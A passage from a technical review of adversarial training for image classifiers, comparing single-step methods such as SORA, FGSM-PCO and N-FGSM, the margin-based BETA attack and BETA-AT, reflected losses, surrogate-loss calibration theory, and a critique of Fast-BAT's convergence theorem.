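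Gradient alignment was steadier in this benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.62. But in the 110-epoch experiments of Wang and colleagues, it finished with zero robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same ε, and it collapsed in nine of ten runs on CIFAR-100. De Jorge and colleagues had to change ρ for different values of ε, and they found no competitive setting for a wide network on SVHN at ε = 6/255 and above.

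### Estimating curvature from the weight update

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, replaces the linear model along the attack direction with a quadratic one. Let g be the gradient at the start z, let s = sign(g), and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in δ. Along s, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(\theta,z+\alpha s)\approx\ell(\theta,z)+\alpha\|g\|_1+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,s^{\top}Hs.$$

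When $s^{\top}Hs$ is negative, this has its maximum at $\alpha^*=-\|g\|_1/(s^{\top}Hs)$. Computing the curvature $s^{\top}Hs$ directly would need double backpropagation. SORA instead uses the gradient g′ at the attacked image, which is approximately g + αHs. Multiplying by s and substituting gives

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{s^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

The ratio r compares the slope along the attack direction at the end of the step with the slope at the start. It is 1 if the loss is linear along the step and 0 if the step ends at a peak. A negative r means the step has gone past the peak, and if r is −1, the peak is at the midpoint of the step under the quadratic model.

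In the earlier one-pixel example, a step from t = 0.1ε to t = ε gives r ≈ −1.05, and the formula shortens the step from 0.9ε to 0.44ε. The new step ends at t = 0.54ε, where the loss is 2.09, close to the maximum of 2.10. The original step reached a loss of only 0.10.

As with PertAlign, getting g′ takes almost no extra computation, because SORA continues the weight update's backward pass through one more layer, to the input. This happens after the attack on the current batch, so SORA uses the result for the next one. It keeps a running average of r, with weight 0.05 on the newest value, and uses the same maximum step length for all images. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by noting that the weights change little between updates and that collapse affects almost all images at once.

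In practice, SORA replaces the numerator α in the derivation with a constant, 0.02, and caps the result at 2ε. It then draws a separate step length for each colour value, uniformly between zero and this maximum, and does not clip the perturbation to the ε-box. At ε = 8/255, the cap applies whenever the averaged r is above about 0.68. Below that, the steps get shorter as r falls, but they are no longer chosen to reach the peak of the quadratic model.

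On CIFAR-10, the maximum step stayed at its cap except in a few early batches, so the curvature estimate had almost no effect. In practice, SORA added random variation to the attack, much as N-FGSM does. For a fixed gradient sign, both methods shift each pixel value by an amount that varies randomly around an average of ε.

The medical images of PathMNIST are a better test, because there the maximum step kept changing. SORA's lead over N-FGSM under AutoAttack, 35.54% to 1.90%, comes from this dataset. An ablation on the same images shows which parts matter:

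| Version of SORA | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.69% | 45.56% |
| Without random step lengths | 85.67% | 45.35% |
| With a clamped step size | 86.82% | 34.08% |
| Without the curvature-based maximum | 89.93% | 17.23% |

Teymourian and colleagues argue that collapse comes partly from training on perturbations of a fixed size, and they emphasise varying the step lengths. But removing the random lengths lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, while removing the curvature-based maximum lowered it by 28. On these images, choosing the right maximum mattered far more than varying the steps below it.

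The advantage was smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At ε = 8/255, SORA had 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack and 57.26% clean accuracy, compared with 15.52% and 49.38% for N-FGSM. SORA used the same settings on every dataset. For its rivals on PathMNIST, a search found either no settings that worked or only settings that did much worse on other datasets, such as CIFAR-10.

### Mixing old and new perturbations

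FGSM-PCO, the method of Wang and colleagues, changes how the attack and the weight updates alternate. It keeps each image's perturbation from the previous epoch and mixes it with a new one.

Let $\delta_{t-1}$ be the old perturbation and s the sign of the loss gradient there. Let κ be the probability that the network assigns to the correct label at $\delta_{t-1}+\varepsilon s$. The training perturbation is

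$$\delta_{\mathrm{train}}=\kappa\,\delta_{t-1}+(1-\kappa)\big(\delta_{t-1}+2\varepsilon s\big).$$

Collecting terms turns the mixture into a single step from the old perturbation:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{train}}=\delta_{t-1}+2(1-\kappa)\,\varepsilon s.$$

The rule sets a separate step length for each image. At κ = 0.5 the step is ε, and at κ = 0.95 it is 0.1ε. When a network collapses, its confidence on single-step examples rises, and training falls back on the old perturbations. A shorter step also stays closer to the point where the attack computed its gradient, which limits the error of the linear model. But high confidence can also mean that the network handles the image well throughout the box, and in that case the rule shortens a step that was working.

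The published algorithm stores $\delta_{t-1}+\varepsilon s$ for the next epoch without clipping it. Repeated steps in the same direction would push the perturbation outside the ε-box almost immediately, so the actual code presumably clips it somewhere.

FGSM-PCO also adds a penalty, with weight 10, to the upper-level loss, meant to make predictions consistent. The penalty is the squared difference between the network's outputs on the old and new attacked images, minus the squared difference between its outputs on the new and mixed ones. If the outputs are linear along the step and change by u between the old and new images, the penalty equals 4κ(1 − κ)‖u‖². It therefore discourages large changes despite the subtraction, but it weakens as κ approaches 1.

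Wang and colleagues tested whether FGSM-PCO can repair a collapsed network by switching to it partway through two runs. Plain FGSM training had collapsed on CIFAR-10 at epoch 16, and FGSM-MEP on Tiny-ImageNet at epoch 50. The switch restored robustness to PGD in both cases. Most other repairs only try to prevent collapse, so the result is useful, although it rests on two runs. FGSM-PCO also had no collapses in ten runs on CIFAR-100 with the wide network. In their ablation, the penalty prevented collapse, so the mixing rule may not be solely responsible for these results.

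The accuracy gains are less secure. These are the results from the best checkpoints on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, all from the same 110-epoch experiment:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 82.57% | 53.19% | 48.77% | 199 |
| FGSM-MEP | 81.72% | 55.13% | 48.23% | 57 |
| FGSM-PCO | 82.05% | 56.32% | 48.04% | 60 |

Under PGD-10, FGSM-PCO scores 3.1 points higher than multi-step training. Under AutoAttack, it is the least robust of the three methods by a small margin. It uses a third less memory than FGSM-MEP.

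Wang and colleagues use the ordinary min-max objective, in which attacker and defender share one loss, although they describe their perspective as bi-level. Their weight update treats the perturbations as constants, so it contains no implicit gradient. They are bi-level only in the sense that one problem is nested inside the other, so the success of their method, FGSM-PCO, is not evidence for differentiating through the attack as Fast-BAT does.

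### How close single-step training now comes

The papers above use different networks and schedules, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. The next table uses Pan and Yao's benchmark, which trains every method under the same settings. Pan gives ε as 8/255 for this protocol. Accuracies are measured under AutoAttack and averaged over three seeds, and the time is for CIFAR-10. The benchmark does not include SORA or Fast-BAT.

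| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 2,647 |
| Gradient alignment | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 2,943 |
| FGSM-PCO | 48.52% | 19.97% | 11.24% | 2,997 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 |

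N-FGSM gains 4.7 points over Fast-AT on CIFAR-10 with 39 more seconds of training. FGSM-PGI comes within 0.6 points of PGD training on all three datasets and takes a little over a third of the time on CIFAR-10. FGSM-PCO does well on CIFAR-10 but is less robust than Fast-AT on the other two datasets. Its clean accuracy on those two is unusually high, at 59.67% on Tiny-ImageNet compared with 48.07% for PGD training.

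The ranking again depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-PGI scores 1.7 points higher than PGD training under 50-step PGD, but 0.6 points lower under AutoAttack. A claim that single-step training now outperforms multi-step training therefore needs support from AutoAttack results.

Pan later closed the rest of the gap with a method that repairs the weights instead of the attack. It combines a single-step attack with two penalties that keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close. After each epoch, it checks accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. If that accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the method replaces the current weights with their moving average, which usually stays robust for some time after the current weights collapse.

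With this safeguard, Pan's method averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. This was level with PGD training on CIFAR-10 and slightly higher on the other two datasets. A run took 1.05 hours, about half as long as PGD training. However, Pan tuned the penalties separately for each dataset, and the PGD baseline had none. A multi-step method with the same penalties might well outperform Pan's again, so the results do not show that one attack step is as good as several.

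Collapse is still a problem at ε = 8/255. Without the safeguard, the two collapsed runs lowered the CIFAR-10 average of Pan's method to 29.1%. The result is also sensitive to when the reset happens. On one seed, a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.61%, but a threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch and the run ended at 7.94%. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with the safeguard collapsed, but Pan calculates that this is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The safeguard also cannot detect a collapse in which accuracy on the held-out images stays high, as happened in one further run.

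The benchmark's averages partly hide the problem because they come from the best checkpoint of averaged weights. Pan examined the benchmark's published training curves and counted 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights collapsed. The averaged weights never collapsed in seven of those runs.

There is much less evidence that single-step training can match multi-step training at larger ε. The 2026 comparisons in which it comes close under AutoAttack all use ε = 8/255. At 16/255, Zhao and colleagues still saw both Fast-AT and gradient alignment collapse.

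## Giving the attacker a different objective

N-FGSM, SORA and gradient alignment change how the attack moves or what the defender penalises, but the attacker still tries to raise the defender's own loss. Robey and colleagues (ICLR 2024) regard this shared loss as the underlying mistake, so they keep cross-entropy for the defender and give the attacker a different function to maximise.

### How an upper bound misleads the attacker

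The attacker and defender both ultimately care about the classification error, which is 1 if a wrong class has the highest score and 0 otherwise. This error gives no useful gradient because it jumps between two values, so training uses a surrogate loss instead. Cross-entropy is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on any misclassified image, so cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the error.

A defender who makes an upper bound small also makes the error small. An attacker who makes it large may achieve nothing, because the bound can rise while the error stays at 0. Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible outputs, which look like this for ten classes:

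| Correct class | Wrong classes | Cross-entropy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | eight at 0.10, one at 0.09 | 2.21 | 0 |
| 0.49 | one at 0.51, the rest at 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first output and fails, although the second would have succeeded.

Both outputs can occur for the same image. Suppose the class scores change linearly as one pixel value moves across its interval. We can choose any scores for the two ends, so the ends can produce these two outputs, with tiny probabilities in place of the zeros. Cross-entropy is convex along that line, so its maximum is at an end, and even an exact attacker chooses the first output because its loss is higher.

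Robey and colleagues write that the loss can be arbitrarily large without causing an error, but this requires the number of classes to grow. With K classes, a correctly classified image gives its own class a probability of at least 1/K, so its loss is at most ln K. For CIFAR-10 that limit is 2.30, and an attacker who pushes the loss above it has found an error.

They also claim in their abstract that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness, which goes too far. If the attacker finds the true maximum of the loss on each image, the share of images on which any attack can succeed is at most the average of these maxima divided by ln 2. An average of 0.2 would limit the robust error to 29%. The bound still holds when the attacker maximises cross-entropy, though it is useless once the average exceeds 0.69. In the example, a defender who keeps lowering the first loss eventually brings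 it below 0.71, and the attacker then switches to the second output.

The attacker here wants exactly the opposite of what the defender wants, unlike Brückner and Scheffer's fraudster, who wants money. The two players use different objectives only because each needs a different smooth substitute for the error.

### The negative margin

Write $f_j(x+\delta)$ for the network's score for class j. The negative margin of a wrong class j is

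$$M_j(\theta,\delta)=f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta),$$

which is positive when class j outscores the correct class y. Robey and colleagues let the attacker maximise $M_j$ over all perturbations in C and all wrong classes. Their central proposition is that this solves the original error problem. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error. If it is negative, the correct class wins everywhere in C, so no attack can succeed and every perturbation is equally good. A maximum of exactly zero is a tie, and the result depends on how the classifier breaks ties.

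Cross-entropy is a function of the same margins:

$$\ell=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{M_j}\Big),\qquad \nabla_\delta\,\ell=\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,\nabla_\delta M_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class j. A cross-entropy attacker therefore maximises a soft version of the largest margin, to which all wrong classes contribute. In the ten-class example, nine weak rivals together outweigh one strong one. With only two classes there is a single margin, and the loss rises whenever it does. Both attackers then choose the same perturbation, so the mismatch is purely a multi-class problem.

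Robey and colleagues' second example shows how an attacker that maximises cross-entropy can miss an error within its reach. A linear classifier gives an input the scores 1, 0 and 0, with the first class correct, and the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. A sideways move raises the score of one wrong class, and the opposite move raises the other's, so the two effects cancel in the cross-entropy gradient. The attacker therefore only lowers the correct class's score, reaching 0.2, 0 and 0, where the loss is 0.97 and the prediction is still correct. Moving diagonally towards one wrong class gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, which makes the prediction wrong although the loss is only 0.92. This failure depends on the Euclidean limit. If each coordinate could move by 0.8 independently, the cross-entropy attacker would reach a corner of the allowed region where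 the prediction is wrong.

The proposition applies only to exact maxima. Any perturbation with a positive margin causes an error, however the attacker found it, but a negative margin proves robustness only if it is the maximum over the whole box. The margin of a deep network is not concave in δ, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum below zero and miss an error elsewhere.

The formulation also has this difficulty in training. When a method replaces a non-convex lower-level problem with the condition that its gradient be zero, it minimises the upper-level loss over all stationary points of the lower level, as Abolfazli, Sharifi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization*. For adversarial training, these stationary points include weak attacks.

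### The BETA attack and what it costs

Robey and colleagues call their attack BETA, for best targeted attack. It works on each image as follows:

1. Start a separate perturbation $\delta_j$ for every wrong class j.
2. Move each $\delta_j$ along the gradient of its own margin $M_j$ and clip it to C. Repeat this for T steps.
3. Return the perturbation with the largest margin.

The training algorithm, BETA-AT, runs this attack on each image and then updates the weights using the gradient of the cross-entropy at the perturbation the attack returns.

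Each attack step needs a gradient for every wrong class. On CIFAR-10, ten steps take 90 attack gradients, and the weight update brings the total to 91, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD training. The total is 991 with 100 classes and 9,991 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Processing the classes in parallel does not reduce the amount of arithmetic.

Targeting only the highest-scoring wrong class would take much less computation, but it can miss errors. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, give an example with class scores 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂ at the input (1, 0), where the first class is correct and the attacker may move the input by 0.3. No allowed move can raise the second class, the runner-up, above the first, because its score is always half as large. The third class has the lowest score at the original input but the highest at (1, 0.3), where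 the scores are 2, 1 and 3. BETA finds this error because it tries every class. A single cross-entropy step of length 0.3 also finds it, because the third class contributes to the gradient. The soft maximum can therefore help a gradient search that follows one perturbation, even though it can mislead an exact attacker.

BETA-AT holds the returned perturbation fixed during the weight update, as PGD training does. This omits an implicit-gradient term that is generally nonzero, even if the attack is exact, because the cross-entropy also depends on the margins that the attacker did not maximise. The term is zero where clipping holds every coordinate of the perturbation in place. Robey and colleagues do not compare training with and without the term, so its effect on real networks is unknown.

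An appendix proposes a smoother version that trains on the perturbations for all wrong classes, with weights proportional to $e^{\mu M_j}$ for a constant μ. Robey and colleagues justify it by treating the smoothed quantity, $\frac1\mu\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\mu M_j}$, as a lower bound on the largest margin, but it is an upper bound and can exceed the largest margin by up to ln(K − 1)/μ. Each perturbation still maximises its own margin, so the mistake affects the stated guarantee but not the attacks.

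### BETA as a test of robustness

Robey and colleagues ran BETA on nine of the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench at ε = 8/255, with 30 steps and one restart. They used RMSprop, a standard optimiser that rescales each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient. Measured accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, a difference of at most 17 images in 10,000. BETA was about five times faster on average.

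They also ran APGD-T, the attack within AutoAttack that targets wrong classes individually, with the same number of steps and restarts. It tied with BETA on one model and was stronger on the other eight by at most 0.13 points. So targeting wrong classes individually, as an existing attack already did, explains BETA's accuracy as well as the new formulation does. Robey and colleagues credit Gowal and co-authors with observing in 2019 that attacking many target classes gives better estimates of robustness. BETA's contribution is evidence that a standard optimiser is enough, without AutoAttack's rules for adjusting the step size.

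All nine models were already robust under AutoAttack, so the close agreement does not show that BETA would expose a network with misleading gradients. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free search for such networks.

### Robust overfitting

In a long run of PGD training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls by several points over many epochs. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied this in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. It is a failure to generalise, since the network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. Catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, is sudden and affects the training images too.

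Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the shared surrogate and report that BETA-AT eliminates it. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and compared the best checkpoint, selected on held-out images, with the last. In the table, MART is a variant of multi-step training that emphasises misclassified images, and APGD is a version of PGD with an adaptive step size.

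| Training method | Clean, best | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | BETA, best | BETA, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.96% | 42.64% | 1.49% | 40.30% | 0.04% | 41.56% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 46.74% | 39.90% | 43.64% | 40.21% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 49.08% | 41.12% | 44.81% | 41.22% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02% | 44.02% | 43.22% | 42.62% | 42.61% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
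| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.67% | 45.39% | 44.54% | 44.36% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.96% | 48.67% | 46.91% | 45.90% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Both kinds of overfitting appear here. The FGSM network lost almost all its robustness by the end of training, and the PGD network lost 6.8 points under ten-step PGD. Ten-step BETA-AT lost 0.3 points. Twenty-step BETA-AT lost 1.3 points under PGD and 1.0 under BETA, so "eliminates" slightly overstates the result.

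The advantage largely disappears with early stopping. At their best checkpoints, ten-step BETA-AT and ten-step PGD training have nearly the same accuracy under APGD, at 44.32% and 44.36%. BETA-AT leads by 0.9 points under the BETA attack, but that is the attack it trained against. It also has 1.7 points more clean accuracy, but uses about eight times as many gradients. Twenty-step BETA-AT beats PGD training by 0.9 points under APGD, but it uses 181 gradients per weight update and has 1.6 points less clean accuracy. The table doesn't include the spread over random seeds, so differences this small may not be reliable.

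At the last checkpoint, the PGD-trained network scores 42.62% under APGD but 39.90% under ten-step PGD, which should be the weaker attack, and 39.45% under 40-step PGD. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 39.45%, so APGD missed successful perturbations for at least 317 of the 10,000 test images. The last MART checkpoint shows the same reversal. Something may have gone wrong in the APGD evaluation, since APGD is stronger than PGD at the best checkpoints. The choice of attack also affects the measured size of the problem BETA-AT is meant to remove. Between the best and last checkpoints, PGD training loses 6.8 points under ten-step PGD but only 1.7 under APGD.

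The best checkpoint in the FGSM row classifies 94.26% of FGSM images correctly, well above its clean accuracy. This is normally a sign of collapse, but the checkpoint still classifies 42.64% of images correctly under ten-step PGD.

Even if BETA-AT reliably prevents robust overfitting, the experiment does not show why, because the method both changes the attacker's objective and runs nine attacks per image. A run that followed only the largest margin with a single perturbation would help to separate these changes. Two-class problems would provide another test, since the two objectives have the same exact maximisers there. Any robust overfitting in ordinary adversarial training on those problems would need another explanation, such as imperfect attacks or memorisation.

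BETA-AT also does not fix single-step training. A single step along a margin gradient still relies on a linear approximation, and the margin can rise and then fall within the box, just as the loss can. On CIFAR-10, taking one such step for each of the nine wrong classes would require more attack gradients than seven-step PGD.

### Reflecting the loss

Mianjy and Arora, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, start from the same mismatch in the two-class case. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and let z be y times the network's output, so that z is negative for an error. The defender minimises ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), and the attacker maximises the reflected loss

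$$\ell_-(z)=-\ell(-z)=-\log(1+e^{z}).$$

The reflected loss is concave in z and always lies below the classification error. It and cross-entropy both fall as z grows, so they have the same exact maximisers. Their gradients differ greatly on a confident network. At z = 10, the slope has magnitude 0.00005 for cross-entropy and almost 1 for the reflected loss. This difference matters only for attacks whose steps scale with the gradient, since signed steps don't depend on its size.

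Mianjy and Arora's results on the MNIST digits 0 and 1 fit this account. Against an ordinarily trained two-layer network, PGD with a Euclidean limit of 2 raised the error rate to 0.3% using cross-entropy and to 25.6% using the reflected loss. FGSM and its iterated version, which take signed steps, gave the same results with either loss to three decimal places. So in this setting the benefit comes from a stronger gradient, not a better-placed maximum.

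They also prove that adversarial training with the reflected loss succeeds, under these conditions:

- The task has two classes, and a linear classifier can separate the data with a margin γ.
- The attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance ν smaller than γ.
- The network has two layers with leaky ReLU activations, which multiply negative values by a slope α instead of setting them to zero. Training changes only the first layer.

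The network can have any width and any bounded initialisation. The number of training iterations grows in proportion to 1/(γ − ν)² as the attack size approaches the margin. This is one of the few results that also cover the PGD attack inside the training loop, whereas earlier work assumed an optimal attack.

The guarantee covers only part of the robust error. It counts an attack as successful if it pushes the output at least β past the decision boundary, after scaling the first-layer weights to unit length. For m hidden units with output weights of κ or −κ, the theorem requires

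$$\beta\ \ge\ 2(1-\alpha)\,\nu\kappa\sqrt m.$$

But a gradient bound in Mianjy and Arora's own proof implies that moving the input by ν can change the scaled output by at most $\nu\kappa\sqrt m$. If α is below 1/2, no attack can push a correctly classified input as far as β past the boundary, so the theorem covers only inputs that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Leaky ReLU slopes are usually far below 1/2. A corollary allows β to be arbitrarily small by shrinking κ, but this shrinks the outputs by the same factor. The requirement disappears only at α = 1, when the network is linear and the guarantee applies to the full robust error.

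On CIFAR-10, Mianjy and Arora targeted the most likely wrong class and otherwise followed Zhang and colleagues' 20-epoch setup. With 16 attack steps at ε = 8/255, accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 48.79% with the reflected loss and 48.92% without it. The difference was never much more than 0.6 points in any of their settings. This counts against the idea that a misdirected attacker substantially weakens ordinary adversarial training, although 20 epochs may be too short for robust overfitting to appear.

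### Which losses are consistent under attack

Statisticians have long studied when minimising a surrogate also minimises the error. A surrogate is consistent if bringing its average loss towards its minimum always brings the error towards its own minimum. Calibration is the same requirement at a single input, whose label may be random. Without an attacker, the two are equivalent for continuous losses φ(z), and standard convex choices such as the logistic loss satisfy both. With an attacker, the loss at one input depends on the scores at its neighbours, and calibration is still necessary for consistency but may not be sufficient.

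In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) proved that no convex surrogate is calibrated under attack for linear models. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) extended this result to one-layer ReLU networks, for convex losses that the attacker maximises. They also showed that calibration does not guarantee consistency, and that no continuous surrogate is consistent for every data distribution.

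Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, object that both papers define the error so that a score of exactly zero is wrong for either label. If the data consist of a single input that is equally likely to be labelled 1 or −1, the expected convex loss is lowest at a score of zero. This definition counts that score as an error every time, while any other score is wrong only half the time. Convex losses would then be inconsistent even without an attacker, which contradicts the classical theory.

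Meunier and colleagues instead assign a zero score to one of the classes, and still find that no convex loss is calibrated under attack. If the score is 0.01 on one side of the same ambiguous input and −0.01 on the other, the worst-case logistic loss is 0.698, close to its minimum of 0.693. But the attacker can always move the input to the side where it is misclassified, so the error is 1, while a classifier whose score has the same sign everywhere has an error of 1/2. Moving the scores closer to zero brings the loss even closer to its minimum but leaves the error at 1.

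All three papers agree that convex losses are not calibrated under attack, although Robey and colleagues describe the work of Awasthi and co-authors as a challenge to the claim about these losses. The papers disagree about the definition of the error and the step from calibration to consistency.

A loss can avoid the problem if its average on the ambiguous input is higher for scores near zero than for large scores of either sign. Meunier and colleagues prove that this holds for a shifted sigmoid, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(z−τ)) with τ > 0. At τ = 1, the average loss is 0.73 at a score of zero and approaches 0.5 for large scores of either sign. The shifted sigmoid is calibrated under attack, but they could not prove it consistent. They proved a weaker result, that minimising such a loss also minimises the error against an optimal attack fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can respond to the trained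 classifier.

These negative results depend on ambiguous inputs. Bao and co-authors found that convex losses can be calibrated if the label probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 1/2. Meunier and colleagues proved that every ordinarily calibrated margin loss is consistent under attack if some classifier has zero robust error. Photographs with perturbations of 8/255 may nearly meet this condition, since people can still recognise them. But the theorem allows any measurable classifier, and a particular network may be unable to represent one with zero robust error.

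*On achieving optimal adversarial test error* proves that adversarial training of shallow networks can reach the lowest possible adversarial test error for general data distributions. The proof requires early stopping and an idealised attacker that always finds the best perturbation.

The theory also limits what Robey and colleagues can claim for their formulation. They call cross-entropy a principled, guarantee-preserving choice for the defender. With two classes, however, the same perturbations exactly maximise both the margin and the cross-entropy, so their formulation reduces to ordinary min-max training and shares its lack of calibration. For more classes, they leave open how BETA relates to the consistency results that Frank and Niles-Weed proved for margin-based losses in 2023. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates the BETA work, still lists the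 attack's convergence and how much data BETA-AT needs as future work. No independent replication of BETA-AT has been found.

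## What the theorems guarantee against projected gradient attacks

Zhang and colleagues cite the lack of theoretical guarantees as a weakness of earlier fast methods, and prove a convergence theorem for Fast-BAT. The theorem bounds the norm of a gradient during training. Deriving a guarantee of accuracy under PGD from this bound would take several further steps, each requiring a condition that the theorem does not provide.

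### Fast-BAT's convergence theorem

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average of $\ell(\theta,\delta^*(\theta))$ over the N training images, where each image has its own attack. For T weight updates with step size α and batches of b images, the theorem gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|_2^2\ \le\ \frac{4(L_0-L^*)}{\alpha T}+4\|\beta(b)\|_2^2+4\alpha\sigma^2.$$

The left side is the average squared length of the gradient over the whole run. L₀ is the objective at the initial weights, and L\* is its lowest possible value. The bias β(b) is the difference between the average mini-batch gradient and the gradient on the full training set. By assumption, the random noise around that average has an expected squared length of σ²(1 + ‖∇L‖²), where σ² is a constant.

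The proof also assumes that ∇L changes at a rate of at most S as the weights move. For any change h in the weights, this gives

$$L(\theta+h)\ \le\ L(\theta)+\nabla L(\theta)^{\top}h+\frac S2\|h\|_2^2.$$

Now let h be one training update, which is −α times the sum of the true gradient, the bias and the noise. If α is at most 1/(4S(2 + σ²)), averaging over random batches leads to

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta_{t+1})\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,L(\theta_t)-\frac\alpha4\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|_2^2+\alpha\|\beta(b)\|_2^2+\alpha^2S\sigma^2.$$

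Apart from the two error terms, every update lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the squared gradient. The objective can fall by at most L₀ − L\*, so the gradient cannot stay large for the whole run. Adding up the T inequalities and dividing by αT/4 gives the theorem, except that the last term should be 4αSσ², because the printed proof omits the factor S between two lines. The omission changes the size of the bound but not how it depends on T.

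With α = 1/√T, the first and last terms shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so halving them takes four times as many updates. The term 4‖β(b)‖² does not depend on T.

### Why the bias leaves a floor

For a single weight θ with loss L = θ²/2, the gradient is θ. If every gradient estimate is too high by 0.3, training stops at θ = −0.3, because the estimate there is zero, even though the true squared gradient is 0.09.

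Zhang and colleagues describe convergence to a stationary point "or its small neighborhood" in their main text. In the appendix, they obtain the 1/√T rate only if the squared bias, ‖β(b)‖², also shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Otherwise the bound keeps a constant term, whose size they don't estimate. In their CIFAR-10 runs the batch size stayed at 128, and 20 epochs on 45,000 images come to about 7,000 updates. If L₀ − L\* were 2.3 and α = 1/√T, the first term of the bound would be 0.11, and a bias of length 0.5 would add 1.0.

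The source of the bias is less clear than the paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues trace the main difficulty to the implicit-gradient term, which multiplies two derivatives computed from the same mini-batch, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. But each image has its own perturbation, so the exact batch gradient is an average of per-image gradients, and a random batch of any size gives an unbiased estimate of the average over the full dataset. A mini-batch bias can arise only if the images in a batch affect one another.

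Batch normalisation has this effect, because it rescales each image's activations using the other images in the batch. The paper's appendix also averages the attack loss over the batch. If the linearised attack uses this averaged loss with a fixed λ, the attack step depends on the batch size, and a full batch divides each image's input gradient by 45,000. For a slope of 0.01 at ε = 8/255, the main attack step would be about 0.000004, whereas the box allows 0.031. The full-batch objective, for which Zhang and colleagues take the bias to be zero, would then amount to training on clean images. The bias at b = 128 would include most of the difference between adversarial and ordinary training, so there would be no reason to expect it to be small.

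### Do the assumptions hold?

The proof assumes L is smooth, but clipping puts kinks in it. For example, if there is one weight and one perturbation between −1 and 1, with z = 0, λ = 1 and a loss whose slope at z is θ, the attack returns θ clipped to [−1, 1].

If the loss is ℓ = θδ, the objective is θ² when θ is between 0 and 1, and θ when θ is above 1. Its slope drops from 2 to 1 at θ = 1, so no finite S bounds how fast the gradient changes. This drop doesn't affect the proof, which requires only an upper bound on how much the objective can rise.

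The loss ℓ = θδ − δ² is more troublesome because it peaks at δ = θ/2, and the attack step overshoots to δ = θ, where the loss is back at zero. The objective is therefore zero for |θ| ≤ 1 and |θ| − 1 for |θ| > 1. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at θ = 1. Starting just below that point, a small increase in θ can raise the objective by more than the quadratic bound allows, whatever the value of S. So the smoothness assumption can fail where the attack step goes past a peak, as it also does in catastrophic overfitting.

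Even for a smooth objective, the condition on the step size is strict. At the peak learning rate of 0.2, it requires S to be at most 0.625 even without gradient noise, and Zhang and colleagues do not measure S. They also trained with momentum and weight decay, which the analysed update omits.

The analysed update uses one step size for both terms of the gradient, whereas the implemented one gives the implicit term about 0.5% of its full weight at ε = 8/255. If the missing 99.5% is counted as bias, that bias would remain with a full batch, violating the theorem's assumption that β(N) = 0. The appendix also defines δ\* as an exact minimiser of the attack loss over the box, but Fast-BAT solves the linearised problem. If L refers to the exact attack, the difference between the two solutions is also part of the bias.

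### From a small gradient to a robust classifier

Even if training reaches a point where the gradient is exactly zero, the classifier can still be poor. Setting all the weights and biases of a plain ReLU network to zero gives such a point if the classes are equally common. The network then gives every class the same score for any input, so no attack changes its output, but on ten classes its loss is 2.30 and its accuracy is 10%.

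To get from a small gradient to a low loss, one needs something like the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires

$$\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2^2\ \ge\ 2\mu\,\big(L(\theta)-L^*\big)$$

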